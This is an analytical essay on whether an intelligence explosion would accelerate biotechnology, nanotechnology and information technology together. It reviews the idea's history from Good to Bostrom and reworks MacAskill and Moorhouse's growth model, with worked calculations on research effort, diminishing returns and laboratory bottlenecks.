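# How an Intelligence Explosion Could Accelerate Biotechnology, Nanotechnology and Information Technology Together

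## The claim and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI improving AI. Some researchers expect this rise to spread beyond computing. AI systems that can do research could work on drugs, materials and manufacturing as well as on themselves, and progress in all of these areas might then speed up at once. A technology explosion is a large, sustained rise in the rate of technological progress across society, and people who expect one often picture a century's progress arriving in a decade.

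Most of the discussion concerns three fields. Information technology covers computers, networks and software. Biotechnology uses or alters living systems, for instance to make medicines. Nanotechnology works with structures measured in billionths of a metre. Its most ambitious form, molecular manufacturing, would use machines to make large products by placing molecules at exact positions, but nobody has built such machines yet.

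Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people can. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the median person, and they expect the first AGI to outperform people at many tasks because current models already do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at almost all cognitive tasks. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably outdo them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

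That definition measures cognitive work, so a machine could outdo a whole research field in a year by that measure without causing a technology explosion. Research also involves growing cells, building instruments and waiting for results.

An intelligence explosion is one way to get from AGI to superintelligence. AI research is cognitive work, so AGI could do it and build better AI, which could then do the research better. In theory, this loop can make the growth rate of AI capability rise as capability increases, so that capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in finite systems usually slow such growth long before then, producing an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows at what point AI progress would slow.

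### From Good to Bostrom

The idea took about fifty years to reach its present form, and the people who shaped it disagreed about what would trigger the acceleration.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. This corollary matters more for other fields than the explosion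 itself, because it implies that later inventions, in medicine or anything else, could come from machines. His argument includes no mechanism for those inventions, and most of the paper deals with how a machine might represent meaning and recall information. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, started from molecular manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and treated AI largely as a design tool. He expected automated engineering systems, good at technical design but not necessarily at conversation, to design molecular machines much faster than human engineers could. Those machines would in turn make much faster computers for the design systems to run on. Each technology would speed up the other, and fairly narrow software could start the process.

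In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued that greater-than-human intelligence would make all progress far more rapid, including the creation of still more intelligent entities. He reasoned by analogy with animals, which often adapt and invent no faster than natural selection works. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that ran such tests at much higher speeds would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals. Vinge concluded that developments once expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

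Vinge argued that runaway technological progress required superhuman minds. Without them, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "singularity" in history, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress. Vinge thought superhuman minds could come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain, so biotechnology could trigger the runaway progress as well as benefit from it.

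Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. Its contributors expected nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science to merge through the work of human researchers across disciplines, without an intelligence explosion. They expected this because the fields meet at the same scale of matter. A protein and the working parts of a computer chip both have features measured in nanometres, so an instrument or method from one field can serve another.

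In 2005 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued for a general law that technologies, especially information technologies, improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. According to him, this was happening long before useful AI existed. He predicted overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and he included human-level AI, which he expected by 2029, in robotics. He saw this AI as a product of the trend that would later strengthen it, but he thought genetics and nanotechnology could advance before it arrived.

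The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the order of events that most writers now have in mind, in which superintelligence comes first and the technologies follow from it. The book lists six tasks at which a machine might excel enough to gain what Bostrom called a superpower. One is technology research, with biotechnology and nanotechnology among the examples. Another is improving the machine's own intelligence. Bostrom thought a full superintelligence would have both powers, but they are different skills, and a system that is very good at training better AI might still make slow progress in a biology laboratory.

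People confuse these accounts because they share a vocabulary. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, present "technological singularity" as simply a later name for Good's intelligence explosion, and cite both Vinge and Kurzweil. That is roughly right for Vinge but not for Kurzweil, whose curve was already climbing before any machine could improve itself. The difference affects what counts as evidence. A falling price for reading DNA fits Kurzweil's trends, and an instrument that chemists and biologists both use fits the convergence report. But either could occur without an intelligence explosion, so neither shows what such an explosion would do for medicine.

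### Four premises

Without the names and dates, the claim that an intelligence explosion would speed up all these fields together needs four premises:

1. **Capability.** AI becomes able to do research, and then improves quickly.
2. **Labour.** A shortage of research labour is a main reason why other fields move no faster than they do.
3. **Physical inputs.** Researchers, human or artificial, can economise on the experiments, equipment and materials that research consumes, replace them with something else, or expand the supply.
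4. **Nature.** The laws of nature permit the technologies in question.

The capability premise has received most of the attention. Drexler gave one reason to believe it in a later talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), where he described research and development as a collection of relatively narrow technical tasks. On that view, AI can take over research one task at a time, and no single machine has to resemble a human scientist.

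Another reason is that software can be copied. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, a measure that counts a more efficient algorithm as though it were extra hardware. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending about 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold. Ten more years of that growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Each copy of an AI system that can run today could then become more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues do not promise that the trend will last that long, and they note that more advanced systems may each need much more computing power.

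Whether such numbers would matter to a given science depends on the labour premise. A few million artificial researchers would transform a field that moves slowly because it has too few people to read the literature, write code and think up hypotheses, but most of them would have to wait their turn in a field held back by a scarce instrument that everyone needs. A field may also need more and more effort just to keep up its old pace. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between this growing need and what AI can add to research. In the long run, a modest difference between the two growth rates decides the result, and they warn that this difference is hard to measure at the start.

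Vinge's analogy depends heavily on the premise about physical inputs. A mental trial can replace a physical one only if the thinker has a good enough model, which has to come from observation. Engineers have such a model for an ordinary bridge, but researchers mostly lack one for the effects of a new molecule on a human body over ten years. Even where physical trials are still needed, a cleverer researcher might settle a question with one experiment where others would have run ten, and a richer society could build more laboratories. AI research has a milder form of the same difficulty. Genewein and colleagues say it is no "armchair science", because even fully automated researchers would need time, chips and energy for training runs and experiments.

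No amount of intelligence will produce what physics rules out. Genewein and colleagues caution that even AI far beyond the human level would not be certain to cure ageing or to reshape matter at will with nanobots. But molecular machines of some sort are plainly possible, because living cells are full of them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, uses living organisms as a guide to what smarter-than-human AI might build. It rightly treats the time needed to invent and mature such technology as a separate question, since the existence of cells doesn't show whether engineers could make their own version in three years or three hundred.

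Only the capability premise is about how good AI may become. The premises on labour, physical inputs and nature are about how hard it is to develop a particular technology, which can vary from one technology to another. Someone could be certain that superintelligence will exist by 2030 and have no idea whether it would cure Alzheimer's disease by 2035.

Writers on the intelligence explosion have often argued that AI could become highly capable but largely taken for granted that other fields would then speed up. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the evidence on three claims: that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would have a good chance of following, and that the outcome could either destroy everything people value or benefit them enormously. None of the three is about how fast other fields would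 advance, although predicting enormous benefits requires some view of this. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, have complained that this part of the argument still gets too little attention.

### How much faster?

People who accept all four premises can still mean very different things by the conclusion. The weakest version is that each field moves somewhat faster. That could happen without an intelligence explosion, or even much further progress in AI. Genewein and colleagues work through a case in which AI's abilities stay at today's level but their price falls by a factor of four each year. A job that needs a billion dollars' worth of computing now would cost a little under a thousand dollars in ten years. They expect this kind of work to become widely affordable, including runs in which many AI agents propose and compare new uses for existing drugs. Medicine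 would surely gain something from many more good hypotheses, but researchers would still have to test the drugs in patients.

A century's progress in a decade is a much bigger claim, because it means that technology advances at about ten times its former speed for ten years. Forethought, a research organisation, has built a growth model around this version. If a survey of laboratories found that AI had made their projects 25 per cent faster, that would be good evidence that fields are speeding up somewhat, but very little evidence for a tenfold speedup. An imaginary ten-year drug project might need four years of thinking and six years of experiments and trials, with no overlap between them. AI that halves the thinking time saves two years, which makes the project 1.25 times as fast. AI that cuts the thinking time to nothing saves four years, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Beyond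 that, more intelligence helps only if it also shortens the six years of physical work.

A superintelligence could conceivably find a way to develop the same drug with far fewer trials, so a small gain today doesn't rule out a huge one later. But evidence for a huge gain would have to concern the trials, and a survey of time saved on desk work doesn't cover them.

The boldest version of the claim is that most possible technology will arrive within a few years. Its end point is technological maturity, a state in which people or machines have developed nearly every important capability that is physically possible. Vinge's forecast of a million years of developments in one century leans in this direction. It implies progress 10,000 times faster than normal, whereas a century of progress in a decade is only ten times faster. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* happens to use the same figure,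 predicting that superintelligences will think at least 10,000 times faster than people. Thinking that much faster would speed up progress by the same factor only if progress required nothing but thinking.

Even a proven tenfold acceleration would not settle the boldest version of the claim, which also depends on how much possible technology remains to be developed. If the important inventions still to be made would take two centuries at the old pace, research at ten times that pace would finish them in twenty years, but if they would take ten thousand years, it would still need a thousand. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and much of the remaining technology would consist of things no one has thought of yet.

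## How more research labour could speed up technology

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) quantify the labour premise, the idea that other fields are short of researchers. They measure research effort, the total thinking work that people and AI put into research, in human-researcher equivalents. They estimate how fast AI would add to that total, use a standard formula from growth economics to convert effort into progress, and conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

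### When AI effort catches up with human effort

Human research effort grows slowly. In the United States it has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 per cent a year, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). The paper measures effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the growth rate to 4 per cent.

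AI effort grows much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate its growth from two trends as of early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04 for the same number. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If companies used both gains only to run more copies of equally able models, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this an underestimate of the growth in AI effort, because companies also make their models smarter.

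Parity is the point where AI contributes as much to research as people do. If AI's contribution grows 25-fold a year, it adds less than 0.2 per cent to human effort two years before parity and about 4 per cent one year before. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year anyway, so someone watching only the total would notice almost nothing until the last year before parity. A year after parity, AI does about 24 times as much research as people.

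MacAskill and Moorhouse think parity will probably come within two decades and could come well within one. Their calculation starts at parity, so a later date would postpone the result without changing it.

The paper describes two cases for the ten years after parity. In the conservative case, a shortage of electrical power stops training runs from growing, and AI doesn't set off a self-sustaining acceleration in its own software. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and computing power for running models still doubles, so research effort grows 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive case, training runs double in size each year, algorithms improve 5-fold because AI speeds up the work on them, and computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold. Research effort then grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.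 A later passage in the paper gives the conservative figure as ten billion, a thousand times the figure in the paper's table, but the paper's model uses ten million.

### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Ten million times the effort won't produce ten million times the progress. To work out how much it would produce, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, a formula that relates the rate of technological progress to research effort and to the level of technology already reached:

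growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and ^ marks a power. If A and S both start at 1, the constant α is the starting rate of progress, which is assumed to be 0.0125, or 1.25 per cent a year. The exponents λ and β determine how quickly returns diminish.

Adding researchers who work at the same time brings diminishing returns, partly because they duplicate one another's work. Economists call this effect stepping on toes, and the exponent λ accounts for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a hundred times as many researchers make it about 32 times as fast. Making progress ten times as fast takes 21.5 times as many researchers.

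The exponent β measures fishing out, in which further progress takes more effort because people make the easier discoveries first. If β is 2.4, each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces about a fifth as much percentage growth. Because extra researchers also duplicate some of one another's work, restoring the old growth rate takes about nine times as many researchers.

In ordinary times, the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year while problems get harder. These two effects roughly balance, and technology advances at 4 per cent × 0.75 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. This matches American data, in which research effort has multiplied while growth has stayed level or fallen. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, and they found that it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s. Most of that fall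 comes from a 23-fold rise in effort, and the rest from a slowdown in growth of less than twofold. In their best-known example, keeping the number of transistors on a computer chip doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

Fishing out is far more severe in some fields than in others. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the whole economy, and 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research they counted. Those estimates leave out stepping on toes. Taken at face value, they imply that each doubling of chip density takes 15 per cent more researchers than the last to achieve in the same time, while each doubling of corn yields takes at least 20 times as many. Research productivity doesn't always fall, however. It rose for cotton on one measure, and in two categories of cancer research it rose for about a decade before falling.

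MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a slightly different estimate for the whole economy, 3.1, which drops to 2.4 if stepping on toes explains part of the decline. Their main result is the same with either value.

### Solving the equation

The equation has an exact solution. Moving the powers of A to one side and adding up over time gives:

A^β = 1 + αβ ∫ S^λ dt

The integral is the number of years of ordinary progress that the extra effort would produce if there were no fishing out. In the conservative case, with effort growing 5-fold a year for ten years, it comes to about 145,000 years. Fishing out cuts this to 279 years. The product αβ is 0.03, so A^β is about 4,340 and A is about 33, and technology that improves by 1.25 per cent a year takes 279 years to improve 33-fold.

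MacAskill and Moorhouse report a 50-fold improvement and "more than 300 years" of progress, saying only that they found these figures numerically. Calculating in one-year steps, and applying the effort reached at the end of each year to the whole year, gives a 49-fold improvement and 311 years of progress, so a similarly coarse method could explain the difference.

| Yearly growth in research effort | Effort after ten years | Level of technology after ten years | Years of ordinary progress |
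|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 1.5 times | 1.13 times | 10 |
| 2-fold | 1,000 times | 2.8 times | 81 |
| 2.2-fold | 2,700 times | 3.5 times | 100 |
| 5-fold (conservative case) | 10 million times | 33 times | 279 |
| 25-fold (aggressive case) | 100 trillion times | 3,750 times | 659 |

A century of progress in a decade would also take a larger increase in research effort than MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. They put the increase at 600-fold or more over the decade, with effort roughly doubling each year. But doubling every year produces 81 years of progress. A full century takes 2.2-fold growth a year, or about 2,700-fold over the decade.

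The 600-fold figure comes from a shortcut in which research effort jumps 21.5-fold on the first day, making progress ten times as fast, and then grows 40 per cent a year to maintain that pace. But ten years of 40 per cent growth multiplies effort only 29-fold, while the century of 4 per cent growth it is meant to match multiplies effort about 50-fold. The shortcut should therefore give about 1,100-fold. If all the new effort arrived on the first day and then stayed constant, about 250 times the old level would be enough, because all of it would be in use for the whole decade.

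None of these corrections overturns the conclusion. Research effort grows ten-million-fold in the conservative case, but a century's worth of progress requires only 2,700-fold growth. Effort could therefore grow by half as many powers of ten and still be enough.

The exact exponents also matter little. If ordinary progress is steady, β drops out when progress is measured in ordinary years. A higher β makes each further improvement harder, but it also means that an ordinary century contains less improvement, and the two effects cancel. λ makes some difference. The conservative case yields 310 years of progress with no stepping on toes (λ = 1) and 218 with λ = 0.5. For the result to fall below a century, λ would have to be under about 0.27, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that it is above 0.5. To reject the result, a sceptic therefore has to dispute the shape of the equation or the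 numbers that go into S.

### Far outside the data

The shape of the equation is open to dispute. Economists estimated its exponents from more than eighty years in which research effort rose about 20-fold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to a ten-million-fold rise in ten years. They put the number of human researchers today at roughly ten million, so by the end of those ten years the conservative case has the equivalent of a hundred trillion people doing research. In the equation, going from fifty trillion to a hundred trillion still makes progress 68 per cent faster, just as going from five million to ten million did, but nobody has any evidence that this holds at such a scale.

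The speed of the increase may matter as much as its size. Bloom and colleagues note that duplication could be worse if a society tried to double its research in a single year than if it expanded gradually. AI research effort would be growing several-fold a year. They also find no consensus on the value of λ, and one economist has considered values above 1 because researchers can help one another.

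MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that λ might be closer to 1 for AI. When a country hires more human researchers, the later recruits tend to be less able, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work attributing about half of the apparent stepping on toes to this. The millionth copy of an AI model, however, is as able as the first. This is a fair point about recruitment, but it doesn't address duplication. A million copies of one model might well make the same guesses and miss the same possibilities. They might also divide up the work and share results far better than a million people could, and it is hard to know which effect would be larger.

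The other weak point is the number used for S. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers needed to make the same contribution, but they project its growth from the efficiency of algorithms and the supply of chips. This assumes that twice as many AI copies do the work of twice as many researchers. They call the assumption reasonable but acknowledge room for disagreement. In the web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they add that returns from larger training runs seem to be diminishing faster than before, so growth in AI effort could slow.

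MacAskill and Moorhouse use a chess game to argue that counting copies undervalues smarter AI, since one exceptional mind can match a large group. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves that four world-class players had suggested. But the same game suggests that adding more copies of a mediocre researcher might achieve very little on a hard problem. Growth in ability and growth in numbers could have very different effects on science, and the model combines them in a single S.

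The reason research productivity fell is also uncertain. Fishing out is the usual explanation, but Bloom and colleagues mention others, including cuts to basic research and established firms that do research mainly to defend their market position. The online essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating faster, which could be because the engine has reached its limits or for some other reason. If fishing out is weaker than economists think, the equation gives much more progress than 279 years, up to 145,000 years with no fishing out at all, though a figure that large is more a reason to doubt the equation than to expect that much progress.

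### The logarithmic version

MacAskill and Moorhouse supply the most damaging alternative themselves, in a footnote. They suppose that AI researchers first take on the tasks that many workers can share. As more researchers arrive, fewer such tasks remain, until there is almost nothing useful for newcomers to do except wait for experiments that have to follow one another. A different formula describes this:

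growth rate of A = θ · ln(S)

Here θ is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. In the original equation, each tenfold rise in effort multiplies the rate of progress by 5.6. In this one, each tenfold rise adds a fixed amount to that rate, so each equal gain takes ten times as much extra effort as the one before.

They choose the units so that, at today's level, adding 1 per cent to research effort speeds up progress by 0.75 per cent, as in the original model. A ten-million-fold rise in effort lifts growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, about 13 times the old rate. They concede that with this formula the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially since the formula ignores fishing out.

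That concession is too small. Progress reaches 13 times its old rate only at the end of the decade, when effort has finished growing. Over the ten years it averages about seven times the old rate, which amounts to 70 years of progress. Adding fishing out back in, with β = 2.4 and a starting rate of 1.25 per cent, reduces the total to about 38 years. Even the aggressive case, with its hundred-trillion-fold rise, then gives only about 53 years.

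Thirty-eight years of progress in ten would still be an extraordinary acceleration. But when Forethought, the authors' organisation, announced the paper, it said that a century of progress in a decade looks likely "even under conservative assumptions". The assumptions about how fast AI effort grows may well be conservative, but the result depends far more on the assumption that a power law holds over seven powers of ten, which is not conservative.

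The logarithmic formula can't be a correct description of the past, because it implies that technology made no progress at all when research effort was about a quarter of today's level, which at 4 per cent growth was a little over thirty years ago. The power law fits the past reasonably well, but there is no particular reason to expect it to keep fitting once there are more researchers than useful tasks to share among them. The true figure could lie between the two formulas' estimates, which range from a few decades of progress to nearly three centuries, before counting laboratories and materials as separate inputs.

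### What "a century of progress" measures

A year of progress in this model is a year of growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. At 1.25 per cent a year, productivity grows about 3.5-fold in a century, so after a decade containing a century of progress, the same workers and machines could produce about 3.5 times as much.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a century of technological progress in a decade with the inventions of 1925 to 2025, from penicillin and the atomic bomb to genetic engineering and the internet, all arriving within ten years. Productivity statistics, however, count an invention only to the extent that it lets people produce more with the same resources. A cure for a rare disease might hardly affect them, while better warehouse management could raise them much more. Bloom and colleagues had to use other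 measures for medicine, such as the number of new drugs and the fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease, and they give no β for it because those measures aren't growth rates.

Productivity is also an average over the whole economy, which MacAskill and Moorhouse use to defend their conclusion. They argue that a century of progress could happen in a decade even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. The arithmetic is sound, but averaging makes the result much less informative about any one field, so someone who accepts the whole model still has no particular reason to expect new medicines.

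The average can also understate progress. As MacAskill and Moorhouse note, a field that becomes much more productive may shrink as a share of the economy, because people don't buy much more of its product when the price falls. Farming improved enormously and now makes up less than 1 per cent of the American economy, so further improvements in farming add little to the total. If AI brought huge advances in software and mathematics but little elsewhere, measured productivity might rise much less than those advances would suggest.

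What counts as an idea is also disputed. Bloom and colleagues define one as an improvement of a constant percentage, and they admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper. If plant breeders add two bushels an acre to a crop's yield every year, growth is 4 per cent when the yield is 50 bushels and 1 per cent when it is 200. On the percentage measure, the breeders have become a quarter as productive, although they add as much grain each year as before. A commentary on the website of Equitable Growth, a research organisation, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. Alston and Pardey (2022) raise a similar objection in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, using detailed evidence from American agriculture. They accept that research effort has risen much faster than productivity growth, but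 not that research productivity has fallen.

For molecular manufacturing, there isn't even a yield to measure. The machines could first work after 30 years of ordinary progress or after 500, and the equation can't be used to predict which. If an effective treatment for Alzheimer's disease were 40 years away at the ordinary pace, speeding up research on the disease tenfold would bring it in four years. But a tenfold speedup in average progress across the whole economy doesn't guarantee the same speedup for Alzheimer's research, and the 40 years would itself be a guess about biology.

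## Experiments, equipment and waiting time as limits

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main equation has thinking as its only input. But a chemist testing a new catalyst also needs starting materials, a reactor, an instrument to analyse the products and somebody to run the experiment. The chemist then has to wait for the reaction to finish. If the catalyst fails, the result may suggest a better one, which the chemist couldn't have tested earlier because the idea came from the failure.

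Research also needs skilled people, and much of what they know is never written down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. The economist Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that nobody, even at Zeiss, could write down how the company does it, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. An AI system that had read every paper on optics would still have to learn those tricks.

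### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, applies the economic concept of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from adding a little more of it and changing nothing else. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. The AI he has in mind would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It could control laboratory equipment through a computer but would have no body of its own.

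Amodei lists five things that might limit such AI. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals take a certain time to grow and many experiments have to be done in sequence. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose among them, and he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The other three are that some systems are too complex to predict, people impose constraints through laws and habits, and physical laws cannot be broken.

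Complexity can be a very hard limit to overcome. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, a small error in measuring the starting positions grows over time. If the error doubled every day, a thousandfold improvement in the measurement would extend useful forecasts by only about ten days, and a millionfold improvement by only about twenty.

Amodei thinks several of these limits would loosen with time. They might hold AI back heavily at first, until it invented ways around them, such as learning from cells in a dish what now takes live animals. He guesses that AI could make major discoveries in biology come at least ten times as fast. He has worked as a biologist and acknowledges that he is guessing, but the essay contains no calculation that would give ten rather than three or thirty.

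In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, one reader objected that he was too sure of the limits. The reader argued that AI would put far more intellectual labour into each obstacle than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, so no one could be confident that there is no way round. This is a good reason to doubt that the limits are firm, though it doesn't show that a way round exists.

### How well thinking replaces equipment

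Economists analyse this kind of problem using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 0.5 and thinking becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to laboratory work, researchers minimising their costs will raise the ratio of thinking to laboratory work by 0.5 per cent. The scarce input limits total output when the elasticity is below 1, but not when it is 1 or higher.

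MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at exactly 1 when they add physical inputs to their model:

research effort = C^0.7 · P^0.3

C is thinking, and P is physical labour and equipment. The weight of 0.7 comes from figures showing that labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that labour and thinking aren't the same. For instance, those figures include a technician's hours at the bench, so 0.7 may be too high. However, AI might also take over some work now counted as a non-labour expense.

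If P stays fixed, making progress ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with 21.5 times when thinking is the only input. In the conservative case, where thinking grows 5-fold a year, a decade yields about 171 years of ordinary progress instead of 279. Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires thinking to grow about 80,000-fold instead of 2,700-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for only a tenfold increase in this requirement, while their formula gives about thirtyfold. Their conclusion still holds, because thinking grows ten-million-fold over the decade in the conservative case.

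It survives because of the elasticity they chose. With an elasticity of 1, a world with one microscope could keep speeding up its research for ever by adding more thinkers. To see what happens with a lower elasticity, the formula has to become more general:

research effort = (0.7 · C^ρ + 0.3 · P^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and C and P both start at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and with P fixed the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.7/C + 0.3). As thinking (C) grows without limit, 0.7/C approaches zero and research effort approaches 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times its starting level. Some of that effort is duplicated work. Raising research effort to the power λ = 0.75 accounts for this, so the rate of progress rises at most about 2.5-fold. If σ is 0.8, the same steps give a maximum of about 37-fold.

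The table shows how much faster progress would initially go if thinking increased and everything physical stayed the same.

| Increase in thinking | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |
| 1,000 times | 38 times | 13 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 million times | 4,700 times | 33 times | 2.5 times |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 37 times | 2.5 times |

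Elasticities of 1 and 0.8 give almost the same result with ten times as much thinking, but their results differ by a factor of more than a hundred with ten million times as much. Data from the first years of AI-assisted research might therefore fit both values and leave the long-run outcome very uncertain.

These are also only starting rates, and progress gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. Even if unlimited thinking were available from the first day, a decade would yield about 83 years of ordinary progress with an elasticity of 0.8, and about 18 years with an elasticity of 0.5. If physical inputs stay fixed, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires an elasticity of at least about 0.82.

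Physical inputs can also increase. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking combined with ten times as much equipment and bench labour would make progress about 14 times as fast. Once thinking is abundant, the speed of progress depends on how quickly people or machines can build and staff laboratories.

### Steps that nobody can hurry

More spending on equipment doesn't always shorten the wait for a result. In the imaginary drug project, physical work took six of the ten years, which limited the speedup to about 1.7-fold. If steps that nobody can shorten make up only a fifth of a project's duration, the limit rises to fivefold. Making everything else ten times faster would then make the project about 3.6 times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, the steps that nobody can shorten can take up no more than a tenth of the original duration.

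This limit applies to the length of a single project, but a field can run many at once. If each project takes two years and the field starts ten times as many, after two years it gets ten times as many results a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue on similar grounds that fixed lags would delay the start of a decade of rapid progress but not prevent it.

More laboratories can speed up discoveries that don't depend on one another. But if a technology requires twenty experiments that each take six months and depend on the one before, it is ten years away however many laboratories join in. Amodei believes that many of biology's major discoveries, perhaps most, are independent. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would be at least a hundredfold acceleration. He treats them differently because experiments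 and new hardware need a certain number of rounds, and many more rounds fit into a decade than into a year.

### What economists say about bottlenecks

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) traces the economics of self-improving AI to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who derived conditions under which automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. An important obstacle in that work is Baumol's cost disease. Fields that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of spending, so overall growth depends increasingly on the fields that improve slowly.

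Both Joneses have since developed the idea. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) considers a laboratory or research team with a fixed budget, whose work consists of many tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines (here including microscopes as well as AI) can do some. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so brilliant data analysis only partly makes up for sloppy sample preparation.

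One of his results shows how to calculate Amodei's marginal return from a research budget. If machines become 1 per cent better at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by 1 per cent multiplied by their share of the budget. A laboratory that spends 30 per cent of its budget on machines would progress 0.3 per cent faster. As the machines improve, their share of spending falls, so each further improvement helps less.

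Jones's formula also implies a limit on progress. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, infinitely good machines that could do half of the tasks would raise progress per dollar to 4 times what it was when people did everything. If the machines could do 90 per cent of the tasks, the multiple would be 100, and at 99 per cent it would be 10,000. If tasks couldn't substitute for one another at all, the multiples would be 2, 10 and 100. Extending AI to the remaining tasks therefore does far more than improving it at tasks it already does. These limits are generous, because Jones assumes that people are equally productive at every task, so a theorist replaced by a machine would be just as productive at the bench.

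*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) goes further and lets the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as AI technology improves, so the ceiling keeps rising. But the model covers only the replacement of human thinking in AI research and leaves experiments for later work.

Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, which he compares to a chain with weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth would accelerate only after AI had automated the vast majority of these links. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a review in Conversable Economist, notes that Jones expects AI itself to keep improving rapidly.

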